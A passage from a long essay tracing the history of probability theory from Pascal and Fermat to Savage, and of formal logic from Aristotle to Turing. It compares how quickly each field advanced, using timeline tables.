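- at least one double six in 24 throws: 1 − (35/36)^24 ≈ 0.491

Pascal's letter gives the same odds for the first bet, 671 to 625. One more throw of the two dice would have raised the chance of winning the second bet to 0.506.

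Øystein Ore, Cardano's biographer, doubted the usual story that de Méré discovered the problem by losing money, because he thought the difference between 24 and 25 throws was too small to notice in play (cited in Gorroochurn 2011, *Errors of Probability in Historical Context*). By a rough calculation, de Méré would have needed records of more than 13,000 bets, or over 300,000 throws, to distinguish a win rate of 49.1 per cent clearly from bad luck.

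### The problem of points

De Méré's other question was already old. Two players put up equal stakes in a game that goes to the first to win a set number of rounds, but they have to stop while one is ahead. How should they divide the money? Gorroochurn traces the problem to Italian manuscripts from as early as 1380. Luca Pacioli printed a version in 1494 about a ball game to 60 points that stops at 50 to 20. He divided the pot in proportion to the points won.

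Cardano saw that the division should depend on how many rounds each player still needs. If the leader needs *a* more rounds and the opponent needs *b*, he divided the pot between them in the ratio *b*(*b* + 1) to *a*(*a* + 1), which is closer but still wrong. Niccolò Tartaglia, another leading Italian mathematician, gave up on a mathematical answer. *Pascal, Fermat et la géométrie du hasard* (2013) reports that he thought the question was more for a judge than for reason, and that any answer would leave room for a lawsuit.

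Pascal worked backwards from the end of the game. Suppose the first player to win three rounds takes the pot, each player has staked 32 pistoles (gold coins), and the score is 2–1. If the leader wins the next round, he takes all 64. If he loses, the score is 2–2 and each player takes 32. So he is sure of 32 and has an even chance of winning the other 32, which the two players should split equally. His share is 32 + 16 = 48.

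At 2–0, the leader either wins 64 or goes to 2–1, which is worth 48, so his share is halfway between, or 56. At 1–0, he goes either to 2–0, worth 56, or to 1–1, worth 32, so his share is 44. The same method works for a game of any length.

Fermat counted cases instead. At 1–0 the game must finish within four more rounds. He supposed that the players would play all four, even if one of them won sooner. Four rounds have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely sequences of results. The leader needs two more wins and gets them in 11 of the 16, so he should get 11/16 of 64, which is again 44.

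The older rules, applied to the same game, give the leader these shares of the 64 pistoles:

| Score | Pacioli | Cardano | Pascal and Fermat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 42.7 | 48 | 48 |
| 2–0 | 64 | 54.9 | 56 |
| 1–0 | 64 | 42.7 | 44 |

If the game stops after one round, Pacioli's rule gives the whole pot to the winner of that round. Cardano's rule is exactly right at 2–1 and never far off, so a gambler using it would hardly have noticed the error, and it took an argument to show that the rule was only an approximation.

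Someone found the right answer before Pascal and Fermat. In 2002 the historian Raffaella Franci described an Italian manuscript from the first half of the fifteenth century that contains an exact solution, though the manuscript had no known influence.

Pascal also had a shortcut, the triangle of numbers in which each entry is the sum of the two above it. The row for four rounds is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and the last three entries add up to 11. The triangle was not new either, but Pascal was the first to use it for problems of chance. Chivers (2024), in *Rolling the Dice*, mentions much earlier versions from India and China, and David lists several in European textbooks before Pascal.

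### How able people got it wrong

Gilles de Roberval, a professor of mathematics in Paris, objected that Fermat's method counted rounds nobody would play, since players stop as soon as someone has won. Pascal answered that playing on cannot change who has already won, so the players should not mind whether they do. Pascal then made a mistake himself.

Pascal considered a game in which three players needed one, two and two more points. Three more rounds would settle it, and those rounds could go 27 ways. In some of them, the first player gets his point and then another gets two. Pascal thought Fermat's method would treat these as shared wins and divide the money 16 to 5½ to 5½. His own method gave 17 to 5 to 5, so he concluded that Fermat's did not work for more than two players. Fermat replied that whoever gets the points he needs first wins, and later rounds do not count. Counted this way,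 Fermat's method also gives 17 to 5 to 5.

A hundred years later, Jean le Rond d'Alembert revived Roberval's objection in the French *Encyclopédie*, which he helped edit. The chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin is 3/4, but d'Alembert argued that it is 2/3. If the first toss is a head there is no need for another, he reasoned, so there are three possible outcomes (a head, a tail then a head, and two tails), and two of them are successes. He wrongly treated the three as equally likely, when an immediate head happens half the time and each of the others only a quarter of the time. He was not ignorant of the subject, since his article *Dé* in the same work correctly counts the 36 results of two dice and the 216 results of three.

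D'Alembert also believed that after three heads in a row a tail becomes more likely. Gottfried Leibniz, who invented calculus independently of Newton, thought that two dice were as likely to total 12 as 11, but 11 is twice as likely because either die can be the six. Gorroochurn defends d'Alembert, arguing that no one had yet set out what a theory of probability had to assume, so he was entitled to ask why his list of outcomes was worse than the usual one. But d'Alembert could have found his mistake by tossing a coin a few hundred times.

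### From games to lives

The letters between Pascal and Fermat were private. Christiaan Huygens, a young Dutch scientist, visited Paris in 1655 and, according to *Reciprocity as the foundation of Financial Economics* (2013), heard about the problem of points but not its solution. He went home, solved it and wrote the first textbook on probability, which his former teacher published in 1657.

Huygens asked what a fair price for a gamble would be. If someone hides three coins in one hand and seven in the other and lets you choose, the offer is worth five coins. More generally, if there are p equally likely ways to win an amount a and q ways to win b, the gamble is worth

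(p × a + q × b) / (p + q).

This is now called the expected value, and Pascal's argument about the interrupted game is a special case of it. David reports that mathematicians were still using the book half a century later.

Earlier work on probability had needed no data beyond what a gambler could see on the table. In 1662 John Graunt, a London haberdasher, used the city's death records to estimate its population and draw up a table of survival. London's parishes had published weekly counts of burials and causes of death for decades, mainly so that people could watch for plague. Graunt estimated that of every 100 people conceived, 64 would be alive at age six and only one at 76. The counts did not include ages, so much of the table was guesswork based on causes of death. His method owed nothing to Pascal. He added the idea that records of something as unpredictable as death contain steady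 proportions.

With Graunt's kind of table and Huygens's expected value, one can price a life annuity, which pays a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies. The Dutch statesman Johan de Witt did this in 1671. The astronomer Edmond Halley did it better in 1693, using records from Breslau that included ages. He found that an annuity was worth more than 13 times the yearly payment for a ten-year-old, but only about five times for a seventy-year-old. The English government was then charging everyone seven times the yearly payment, which was too little for children and too much for the old.

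Halley pointed this out in print, but governments went on selling annuities without regard to age for much of the following century. The first company to base life insurance premiums on age and a mortality table was the Equitable in London, which opened 69 years after Halley's paper, in 1762.

### Chances that nobody can count

You can work out the chance of rolling a six by counting the faces of the die, but you can't count the ways a person might fall ill. Jacob Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, wanted to know whether such probabilities could be estimated from observation instead. In *Ars Conjectandi*, published in 1713, eight years after his death, he proved that they could. His result, the law of large numbers, is that as the number of trials grows, the probability that the observed proportion falls within any given distance of the true one approaches 1.

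Bernoulli's example is a jar containing three white pebbles for every two black ones. He asked how many you must draw, putting each one back, for the odds to be at least 1,000 to 1 that between 58 and 62 per cent of them are white. His answer was 25,550. Leibniz objected in a letter to Bernoulli that no finite number of observations could determine a probability that depends on infinitely many conditions, and that new diseases might change the odds. Bernoulli replied that a reasonably large number of observations would be good enough in practice.

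Abraham de Moivre, a French Protestant refugee who worked as a tutor in London, made Bernoulli's theorem much more precise. Adding up the entries in a row of Pascal's triangle is impractical when there are thousands of them. In 1733 he showed that a smooth bell-shaped curve, now called the normal distribution, gives almost the same totals. From the width of the curve, he found that the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. By his method, about 6,500 draws are enough in Bernoulli's example. De Moivre also solved de Méré's problem. He showed that an event with a small probability p has an even chance of happening at least once in about 0.693/p trials, or 24.95 trials for a double six.

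Both men reasoned from the known contents of a jar to the likely draws, but someone with a set of records has the draws and wants to infer the contents. Thomas Bayes, an English minister, worked on this reverse problem. In his example, someone throws a ball onto a table where it is equally likely to stop anywhere, and marks its position. You cannot see the table. They then throw more balls and tell you only whether each one stopped to the left or right of the mark. Bayes worked out the probability that the mark lies between any two points, given the number of lefts and rights.

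Bayes did not publish this. After he died, his friend Richard Price found the essay, added an introduction and an appendix, and sent it to the Royal Society in 1763. In 1774, Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a general rule for reasoning from effects to causes, probably without having seen Bayes's essay. The formula for the disease test is Laplace's, though it is now called Bayes's theorem.

Laplace also applied the rule to birth records. Paris had recorded the births of 251,527 boys and 241,945 girls over 26 years, and he calculated that the probability that the true chance of a boy was a half or less was about 1 in 10^42. Another of his results has drawn criticism. Using the rule of succession, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1, because it had risen every day for 5,000 years. The formula assumes that sunrises are like independent draws from a jar of unknown contents,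 which they are not. Laplace immediately added that anyone who understood the cause of sunrises would be far more confident, but his critics tend to leave that out.

### Errors, averages and people

Astronomers needed a way to combine observations that never quite agree, since no single orbit fits every observation of a comet. Sheynin (2017) writes in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* that ancient astronomers dealt with their observations as they saw fit, and that quantitative rules came only in the eighteenth century. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the most important rule, the method of least squares, in 1805. It selects the values that minimize the sum of the squared discrepancies between the observed and calculated positions.

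If three measurements of a length are 10, 11 and 15, the least-squares estimate is 12, because the squared discrepancies add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 and any other value gives a larger total. With one unknown this is the average, but the same rule works for an orbit with six unknowns. In 1809 Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had also been using the method, connected it with de Moivre's bell curve. If measurement errors follow that curve, the least-squares answer is also the most probable one.

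The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet then applied the astronomers' curve to people. From 1835 he described an "average man", around whom real people vary much as observations vary around the true position of a star. In his best-known example, the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers followed the curve closely. Quetelet treated the variation much as an astronomer treats error, but Francis Galton, a cousin of Darwin who studied heredity, was interested in the variation itself.

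In 1886 Galton published the heights of 928 adult children and their parents. Unusually tall parents had tall children, but on average the children were only about two-thirds as far above the norm. He called this regression. A baseball player's disappointing second year after an outstanding first is another example. Galton later invented a measure of correlation, the strength of the connection between two quantities.

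Karl Pearson, a mathematician at University College London, turned Galton's ideas into a set of general techniques. In 1900 he published a test of whether a set of counts differs from what a theory predicts by more than luck would explain. For each count, take the difference from the expected number, square it and divide by the expected number, then add up the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

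David's marble die scores 25.2, which a fair die would reach only about once in 8,000 such experiments. The crystal die scores 1.5, which is ordinary for a fair die. The iron die scores 8.4, which a fair die would reach about one time in seven. David called the iron die "obviously biased" too, and its sides are visibly uneven, but the throws alone are weak evidence against it.

### Small samples and planned experiments

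Pearson's methods needed large samples, but William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness in Dublin, often had only a handful of measurements of barley or beer. The usual formulas estimate the spread of the data from the sample itself, and that estimate is unreliable when the sample is small. Gosset worked out how to correct for this and published the result in 1908 under the name "Student", because Guinness restricted what its staff could publish. With four measurements, a range meant to contain the true average 95 per cent of the time contains it only about 86 per cent of the time if calculated with the old formula. Gosset's correction makes the range about 60 per cent wider.

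He checked his mathematics using existing data. He copied the measurements of 3,000 criminals from a published study onto cards, shuffled the cards and dealt them out in fours.

Ronald Fisher was a mathematician at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London, where he analysed decades of records from experimental fields. Plots differ in soil and drainage, so fertilised plots may do better just because they were better to begin with. In 1925 Fisher recommended assigning treatments to plots at random. Unknown differences between plots then affect the comparison only by chance, and the experimenter can use probability theory to calculate how large a difference chance could produce.

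Fisher's famous illustration is a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. An experimenter gives her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and asks her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so if she is guessing, she has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. Pascal could easily have done this calculation. Fisher's contribution was to see that experimenters can make calculations about games of chance apply to tea, wheat or medicine by adding randomness deliberately.

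Jan Baptist van Helmont, a Flemish doctor, proposed a randomized trial even before Pascal and Fermat wrote to each other. In a book of 1648, he challenged his rivals to take several hundred poor people with fevers and divide them into two groups by lot. He would treat one group, his rivals would treat the other, and they would compare the number of funerals. Nobody accepted. The trial that established the method in medicine came 300 years later, when the British Medical Research Council tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 without it. The United States did not require controlled studies of a new drug's effectiveness until 1962, 37 years after Fisher's book.

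Fisher's tests measured how surprising the data would be if a treatment did nothing, but there are many ways to measure surprise. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl's son, gave a rule for choosing between them. They set an acceptable rate of false alarms, then looked for the test least likely to miss a real effect. For two fully specified hypotheses, the best test divides the probability of the data under the alternative by their probability under the original hypothesis, and rejects the original when this ratio is high enough.

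### What probability is

By 1933 insurers, astronomers and biologists had used probability for generations, and mathematicians still did not agree on what it was. Sheynin says that for much of the nineteenth century they hardly regarded it as a serious branch of their subject. Russian mathematicians, beginning with Pafnuty Chebyshev, had at least made the proofs of its main theorems rigorous. In 1933 their countryman Andrei Kolmogorov reduced the whole theory to a few axioms. The essential ones are short:

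1. No probability is less than zero.
2. The probability that something or other happens is 1.
3. If events cannot happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Kolmogorov used measure theory, a general account of length and area that French mathematicians had developed around 1900, to handle infinitely many outcomes. His third axiom also shows the error in de Méré's arithmetic. A six on the first throw and a six on the second can both happen, so their chances do not simply add.

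The axioms of probability alone would not have refuted d'Alembert, because his three outcomes with a chance of 1/3 each satisfy all of them. To rule out those chances, you also have to assume that the coin is fair and that one toss does not affect the next.

Kolmogorov did not say why a person's beliefs should obey these rules, but the English philosopher Frank Ramsey had given a reason in a paper written in 1926 and published after his death. The Italian Bruno de Finetti found it independently. Suppose you are 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent sure that it will not. You should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for one worth £1 if it stays dry. If you buy both, you pay £1.20 and get back £1, whatever the weather. A person is open to bets of this kind if and only if their beliefs break the rules of probability. In 1954 the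 American statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as if they had probabilities and were maximising an expected value.

### The sequence of steps

Premise 2 is correct in terms of calendar time. Pascal's letters and Savage's book are exactly 300 years apart, and people had been using dice for at least 11,000 years before the letters. A fuller list would add dozens of names and shorten some of the gaps.

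The last column of the table separates steps that needed new data from those that needed only thought. A step is marked "data" if nobody could have taken it without new records or measurements. In several other cases, people noticed the problem because of data but solved it by reasoning. Only three entries after the dice are marked "data", so experiments did not hold up progress for most of this history.

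| Date | Step | Years since previous step | What it built on | Data or thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 10,000 BC | Dice | – | – | – |
| c. 1250 | *De Vetula* counts the 216 results of three dice | About 11,000 | Dice, arithmetic | Thought |
| By 1564 | Cardano treats the faces of an honest die as equal | About 300 | Dice games, arithmetic | Thought |
| 1654 | Pascal and Fermat solve the problem of points | 90 | Italian versions of the problem, the number triangle | Thought |
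| 1657 | Huygens's textbook and expected value | 3 | News of the problem from Paris | Thought |
| 1662 | Graunt's survival table | 5 | London burial records | Data |
| 1713 | Bernoulli's law of large numbers | 51 | Huygens | Thought |
| 1733 | De Moivre's bell curve | 20 | Bernoulli, calculus | Thought |
| 1763 | Bayes and Price reason from results to chances | 30 | De Moivre, calculus | Thought |
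| 1774 | Laplace's general rule for causes | 11 | De Moivre, calculus | Thought |
| 1805 | Least squares | 31 | Astronomy, calculus | Thought; data raised the problem |
| 1835 | Quetelet's average man | 30 | Laplace, official statistics | Data |
| 1886 | Galton's regression | 51 | Quetelet, the bell curve | Data |
| 1900 | Karl Pearson's χ² test | 14 | The bell curve, theory of errors | Thought; data raised the problem |
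| 1908 | Gosset's small-sample method | 8 | Karl Pearson | Thought; data raised the problem |
| 1925 | Fisher's randomised experiments | 17 | Gosset, field trials | Thought; data raised the problem |
| 1933 | Neyman and Egon Pearson's best tests | 8 | Fisher, Gosset | Thought |
| 1933 | Kolmogorov's axioms | 0 | Measure theory, earlier probability | Thought |
| 1954 | Savage completes the work of Ramsey (1926) and de Finetti (1930s) | 21 | The probability calculus, theory of rational choice | Thought |

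## How formal logic was invented

Aristotle worked out the first system of formal logic in the fourth century BC, about 2,000 years before Pascal and Fermat exchanged the letters that began probability theory. European students were still learning his system in the early nineteenth century. Between 1847 and 1936, a few mathematicians and philosophers replaced it with a far more powerful logic.

### Aristotle and the Stoics

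Greek teachers were collecting fallacies and puzzles by about 400 BC. Debates at Plato's Academy were contests with rules. One player defended a claim, and the other asked questions to make him contradict himself. Aristotle wrote a handbook for these contests, the *Topics*. It may count as the earliest surviving work on logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Logic* (2006).

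In his later *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle limited himself to four kinds of sentence: every S is P, no S is P, some S is P, and some S is not P. In a syllogism, a conclusion follows from two such sentences that share a term. For example, every mammal is an animal and every horse is a mammal, so every horse is an animal. Aristotle used letters in place of the terms so that he could study the pattern of an argument apart from its subject.

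Each of the two premises can take any of the four forms, and there are three ways to position the shared term, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations. Aristotle found that 14 of them lead to a conclusion. He took four of these as obvious and derived the other ten from them. He ruled out the remaining 34 with counterexamples. For example, every horse is an animal and every cow is an animal, and no cow is a horse. If you replace "cow" with "mare", the premises are still true, but every mare is a horse. So no conclusion about how the two kinds of animal are related follows from premises of this form.

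In the third century BC the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus developed a different logic, whose smallest units are whole statements. The Stoics wrote "the first" and "the second" where a modern logician would write p and q:

If the first, then the second. But not the second. Therefore not the first.

Chrysippus had five basic kinds of argument and four rules for reducing longer arguments to them. Bobzien (2019), in *Stoic Sequent Logic and Proof Theory*, finds that the closest modern equivalent is a logic programming method that searches for a proof by working backwards from the conclusion.

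Chrysippus wrote more than 300 books on logic, of which only two badly damaged papyri survive. Two of his four rules are lost. Philosophers stopped studying Stoic logic sometime between the third and sixth centuries AD. Scholars did not understand it until the twentieth century, after modern logicians had reinvented the same kind of logic.

### Two accounts of where deduction came from

Greek mathematicians were writing proofs before Aristotle wrote down any rules of logic, and he may have got the idea from them. Knowing who first set out the rules therefore doesn't explain how people came to argue in strict steps.

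The historian Reviel Netz (1999), in *The Shaping of Deduction in Greek Mathematics*, attributes Greek mathematical deduction to the working habits of a few people. A Greek proof came with a diagram whose points had letters, so that the reader could see everything the proof discussed. Mathematicians used a very small vocabulary, usually with one word for each concept, and repeated fixed phrases, which left little room for ambiguity. They also shared a set of results, mostly from Euclid's *Elements*, that any competent reader already knew. A proof about one triangle counted as general because a reader could repeat it, phrase by phrase, for any other triangle.

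Netz searched ancient writings for people who might count as mathematicians and found 144. Allowing for those who left no trace, he estimates that there were about 1,000 in the thousand years from 500 BC. They lived far apart and had no institutions to support them. The estimate excludes people who calculated with pebbles for a living. According to *The two cultures of mathematics in ancient Greece*, nothing is known about them because ancient authors did not think them worth writing about.

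Netz's evidence in *The Shaping of Deduction in Greek Mathematics* comes mainly from a close reading of Euclid, Archimedes and Apollonius. A critic in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2000) points out that all three probably worked within a century of one another. The surviving manuscripts are also much later copies, so some of the habits Netz describes may be those of Byzantine scribes. Another reviewer, Benno Artmann, adds that deduction took shape more than a hundred years before Euclid, and that only one short and doubtful text survives from that time. Netz therefore has good evidence of how Greek proof worked once it existed, but much less of how it began.

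The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes traces deduction to debate in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*. She imagines a Prover who wants to establish a conclusion and a Skeptic who looks for holes in the argument. As *Review of Novaes, C.D. (2020)* explains, a conclusion follows necessarily if Prover can win no matter what objections Skeptic raises. Each step must be clear enough for Skeptic to follow. Both players must also accept the premises for the sake of argument, even if they don't believe them, which Luria's unschooled villagers refused to do. A written proof has no Skeptic present, so the writer answers the objections in advance. In *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, French calls this the "built-in opponent" conception of deduction.

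Her historical evidence includes the contests at the Academy and Aristotle's handbook for them. A psychology experiment also supports her view. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 per cent of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six that discussed the puzzle.

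Debate can't be the whole explanation. Philosophers in ancient India also held formal debates, and one early manual lists 22 ways to lose one, but they produced nothing like Euclid's *Elements*. The two accounts are compatible, since a mathematician writing to a colleague across the Mediterranean had good reason to answer objections in advance. But both depend on thin evidence, and Michael Barany writes in The Spectator's *The vexing problem of ancient Greek mathematics* that the most important thing to know about the subject is how little anyone knows.

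### The head of a horse

Around AD 200 the Greek doctor Galen noticed that some valid arguments fitted neither Aristotle's logic nor the Stoics'. For example, if Dio owns half as much as Theo, and Theo owns half as much as Philo, then Dio owns a quarter of what Philo owns. The argument depends on relations between people, and neither system had rules for relations.

The best-known example of the problem comes from Augustus De Morgan, a mathematician in London. In 1847, as Sánchez Valencia (1991), in *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar*, recounts, he challenged anyone to derive an argument of this kind by syllogisms. His version was about the heads of men, but logicians now usually tell it about horses:

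Every horse is an animal. Therefore every head of a horse is the head of an animal.

If every horse is an animal, then every head of a horse is the head of an animal. This inference is clearly valid, but a textbook syllogism treats "head of a horse" and "head of an animal" as two separate terms. The argument then has the form "every A is B, so every C is D", which would also let you infer "every dog is a cat" from "every horse is an animal".

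Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician, published the first general solution in 1879. He introduced quantifiers, which in modern notation are ∀x, "for every x", and ∃y, "there is at least one y". If → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and Head(x, y) means "x is the head of y", the premise is

∀x (Horse(x) → Animal(x))

and the conclusion is

∀x [∃y (Horse(y) ∧ Head(x, y)) → ∃y (Animal(y) ∧ Head(x, y))].

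In words, if there is a horse that something is the head of, then there is an animal that it is the head of. The proof is short:

1. Let x be the head of some horse, and call the horse Dobbin.
2. Every horse is an animal, so Dobbin is an animal.
3. Therefore x is the head of an animal.
4. Nothing in the argument depended on which head x was, so the conclusion holds for every x.

The variables show which thing is which. In 1974 the philosopher R. G. Wengert suggested a stronger conclusion, in which the animal must be the same creature as the horse. Modern notation can express this by using the same letter for both. *On De Morgan's argument* (1977) argues that De Morgan's own analysis of such inferences could not link a sentence's subject to its predicate in this way.

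Quantifiers can also be nested, and their order matters. For whole numbers, ∀x ∃y (y > x) means that every number has a larger one, which is true. Reversing the quantifiers gives ∃y ∀x (y > x), which means that a single number is larger than all of them, which is false. Calculus is full of statements with nested quantifiers. The standard definition of a limit, for example, uses "for every", "there is" and "for every", in that order.

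### Whether logic stood still

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1787 that logic had not been able to take a single step forward since Aristotle and seemed to be finished. De Morgan did not think it was finished, but he said that it had "made no improvements in century after century" and was the only science that had grown no symbols (quoted in Heinemann, *De Morgan and Logic*).

Many historians now reject this picture. In *A Brief History of Natural Logic* (2007), the logician Johan van Benthem calls the usual story about De Morgan and the horse "misleading and historically quite false", because medieval logicians could already handle many arguments that don't fit the textbook syllogism.

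William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar, had rules for when a term could be replaced with a wider or narrower one. Since every horse is an animal, "a horse sees a man" implies "an animal sees a man", where the new term is wider, but "every animal sees a man" implies "every horse sees a man", where it is narrower. Ockham could tell which replacement was allowed because he had a theory of how words like "every" and "not" affect the terms near them. Medieval logicians also understood that the order of quantifiers matters, some five centuries before Frege. They distinguished "there is a donkey that every man sees" from "every man sees a donkey", and knew that the first implies the second but not the reverse.

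Sánchez Valencia finds that logicians' understanding of these replacements later declined. In the seventeenth century the German logician Joachim Jungius noted that if every circle is a figure, then whoever draws a circle draws a figure, but he took this for granted. Leibniz tried to prove arguments like this one, but his rules also prove that every tail of an animal is the tail of a horse. De Morgan's rules of 1847 had the same fault, since they allow the conclusion that if every man is an animal, whoever kills an animal kills a man.

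Leibniz and De Morgan both made mistakes with sentences in which a term occurs twice. "Every tail of a horse is the tail of a horse" stays true if you change the second "horse" to "animal", but not if you change the first. Neither man had a reliable test for which occurrence to change, although Ockham had one for simpler sentences.

Van Benthem goes further and says the inference about horses' tails is well within the scope of traditional logic. That seems too generous, at least to Ockham. On Sánchez Valencia's reading, Ockham applied his theory only to a whole subject or predicate, so his rules don't cover the word "horse" in "tail of a horse". Van Benthem also accepts that traditional logicians never had a good general account of quantifiers inside quantifiers.

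Khaled El-Rouayheb (2010) found that Arabic logic kept developing after the thirteenth century, though scholars used to believe it had merely repeated itself. For *Relational Syllogisms and the History of Arabic Logic, 900-1900*, he studied manuscripts and rare books that historians had mostly ignored. They showed that logicians argued vigorously about relational inferences from the thirteenth century to the fifteenth. A standard example is "A equals B, and B equals C, so A equals C". The premises of an ordinary syllogism share a complete term, but here the first premise ends with "equal to B" and the second begins with "B". Ottoman logicians came to recognise such inferences as a distinct kind in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, well before De Morgan's challenge. Editors are now working through a vast number of neglected texts, according to El-Rouayheb's *The Development of Arabic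 Logic*, so historians may well find more achievements.

Indian logicians had their own tradition and focused more on what makes something good evidence. Their stock example was inferring from smoke on a hill that there is a fire there. Around AD 500 the Buddhist philosopher Dignāga set three conditions that a good reason must meet. The smoke must be on the hill, there must be other places with both smoke and fire, such as a kitchen, and there must be no place with smoke but no fire. From the fourteenth century, Gaṅgeśa and his followers used a technical form of Sanskrit to describe complicated relations precisely, though it had no symbols like Frege's.

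Leibniz had the most ambitious plan, a language so exact that two people who disagreed could sit down and say "let us calculate". In 1679 he tried assigning numbers to concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", meaning rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every human is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. Negative sentences needed a pair of numbers for each concept, and he never got the scheme to cover all of ordinary reasoning. Many of his papers on logic remained unpublished until 1903.

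Kant was therefore wrong that logic had not advanced since Aristotle, but most of the advances did not lead to others. Logicians lost the Stoics' work, largely dropped the medieval theory because it was complicated, and did not have access to most of what Leibniz had written.

### From Boole to Turing

George Boole, a largely self-taught English mathematician, published *The Mathematical Analysis of Logic* in 1847, the same year as De Morgan's book. He treated logic as a kind of algebra. If x stands for horses and y for mammals, then xy stands for things that are both, and "every horse is a mammal" becomes x = xy. If z stands for animals, "every mammal is an animal" is y = yz. Aristotle's syllogism is then a line of algebra:

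x = xy = x(yz) = (xy)z = xz.

The result, x = xz, means that every horse is an animal.

De Morgan, meanwhile, found conclusions that Aristotle had missed. One of his examples was an old trap for beginners, with the premises "a man eats cheese" and "a mouse eats cheese". The beginner concludes that a man is a mouse, and the teacher replies that nothing follows. De Morgan said it does follow that some things are neither men nor mice, since some things don't eat cheese. These premises have the same form as the ones about horses and cows. Aristotle had considered only what follows about the horses and cows themselves, while De Morgan also considered everything else.

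Boole's letters stood for classes of things, so his algebra could not express relations such as "x is the head of y". De Morgan worked out a logic of relations in the following years. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce developed it further and arrived at quantifiers independently of Frege.

Few people read Frege's book, partly because his formulas branched down the page in an unfamiliar way. In 1889 the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano published axioms for arithmetic in a much more convenient notation that modern notation descends from. Bertrand Russell learned Peano's notation in 1900, and in 1901 he found a contradiction that turned out to affect Frege's later system.

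Most classes are not members of themselves. The class of horses, for example, is not a horse. Russell considered the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Frege's axioms guaranteed that this class existed. Since a contradiction can be used to prove anything, his system could prove every statement, true or false. Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction in 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work on arithmetic was already at the printer's.

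Russell and Alfred North Whitehead spent much of the next decade rebuilding mathematics on rules that exclude such classes. Their *Principia Mathematica*, published in three volumes between 1910 and 1913, takes more than 300 pages to come close to proving that 1 + 1 = 2.

The German mathematician David Hilbert hoped that such systems could settle every mathematical question. He also asked for a mechanical method to decide whether a formula of predicate logic is provable. In 1929 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved an encouraging result, that the rules of predicate logic are enough to derive every valid inference in that language.

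Gödel's 1931 result was much less welcome. He gave each formula a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. If the system proves only truths, it can't prove this sentence, because a proof would make it false. So the sentence is true, and the system can't disprove it either. Adding it as a new axiom doesn't help, because the same method then produces another such sentence.

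To show that Hilbert's mechanical method was impossible, someone had to define what a mechanical method is. Alonzo Church, in Princeton, and Alan Turing, in Cambridge, did so independently in 1936. Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions, and argued that it could do anything a person can do by following rules.

He then showed that there are questions that no such machine can answer. In the usual modern version of the proof, if one program could always tell whether any given program will eventually stop, you could write a second program that uses the first to check whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite. The first program would be wrong about the second, so no program can always tell. Turing also showed how to turn a question about what a machine will do into a question about whether a formula is provable.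 A method for deciding whether any given formula is provable would therefore answer the questions about machines too, so there is no such method.

The same paper describes a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine by reading a description of it from a tape. A programmable computer does essentially the same thing. By the end of 1945, Turing had written a detailed design for an electronic one.

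### The pace compared with probability

None of the steps in logic required new measurements, so their table doesn't need the column that separated data from thought in the probability table. What later logicians did with each step is more revealing.

| Date | Step | Years since previous step | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 350 BC | Aristotle's syllogisms | – | Taught into the nineteenth century |
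| c. 240 BC | Chrysippus's logic of whole statements | About 110 | Forgotten by the sixth century |
| c. AD 500 | Dignāga's conditions for a good reason | About 740 | Influential in India and Tibet |
| c. 1323 | Ockham's rules for replacing terms | About 820 | Largely dropped after the Middle Ages |
| 1679 | Leibniz's numbers for concepts | About 360 | Mostly unpublished until 1903 |
| 1847 | Boole's algebra, De Morgan's *Formal Logic* | 168 | Others soon extended both |
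| 1879 | Frege's quantifiers | 32 | Little read for about twenty years |
| 1889 | Peano's notation | 10 | Russell adopted it in 1900 |
| 1910 | First volume of *Principia Mathematica* | 21 | Gödel studied its system |
| 1931 | Gödel's incompleteness theorem | 21 | Church and Turing built on it |
| 1936 | Church and Turing define computation | 5 | The start of computer science |

The gaps depend on which steps one includes, and a specialist in medieval or Arabic logic would add several steps. But the selection can't explain so large a difference between logic and probability. The longest gap in the probability table after 1654 is 51 years. Logic has gaps of several centuries and then six entries in 89 years, about 4 per cent of the time from Aristotle to Turing.

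In one way, logic supports the argument from slow invention better than probability does. Solving the problem of relations required no instruments or records, yet nobody had a general solution until 1879, although Galen had described the problem by about AD 200. But logicians took only 89 years to get from Boole's first algebra, in 1847, to a theory of what machines can and cannot compute. Whether logic took 2,300 years or 89 to invent depends on why people made so little lasting progress before 1847.

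## Why the methods took so long

Premise 3 of the argument from slow invention is that people took centuries to invent the methods mainly because the ideas were hard. Historians have disagreed about this since at least the 1950s, mostly about probability, whose early arithmetic is so easy that the delay looks strange. Several of their explanations don't involve difficulty, such as that gamblers may have had bad dice or no reason to want a theory.

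### A missing concept of evidence

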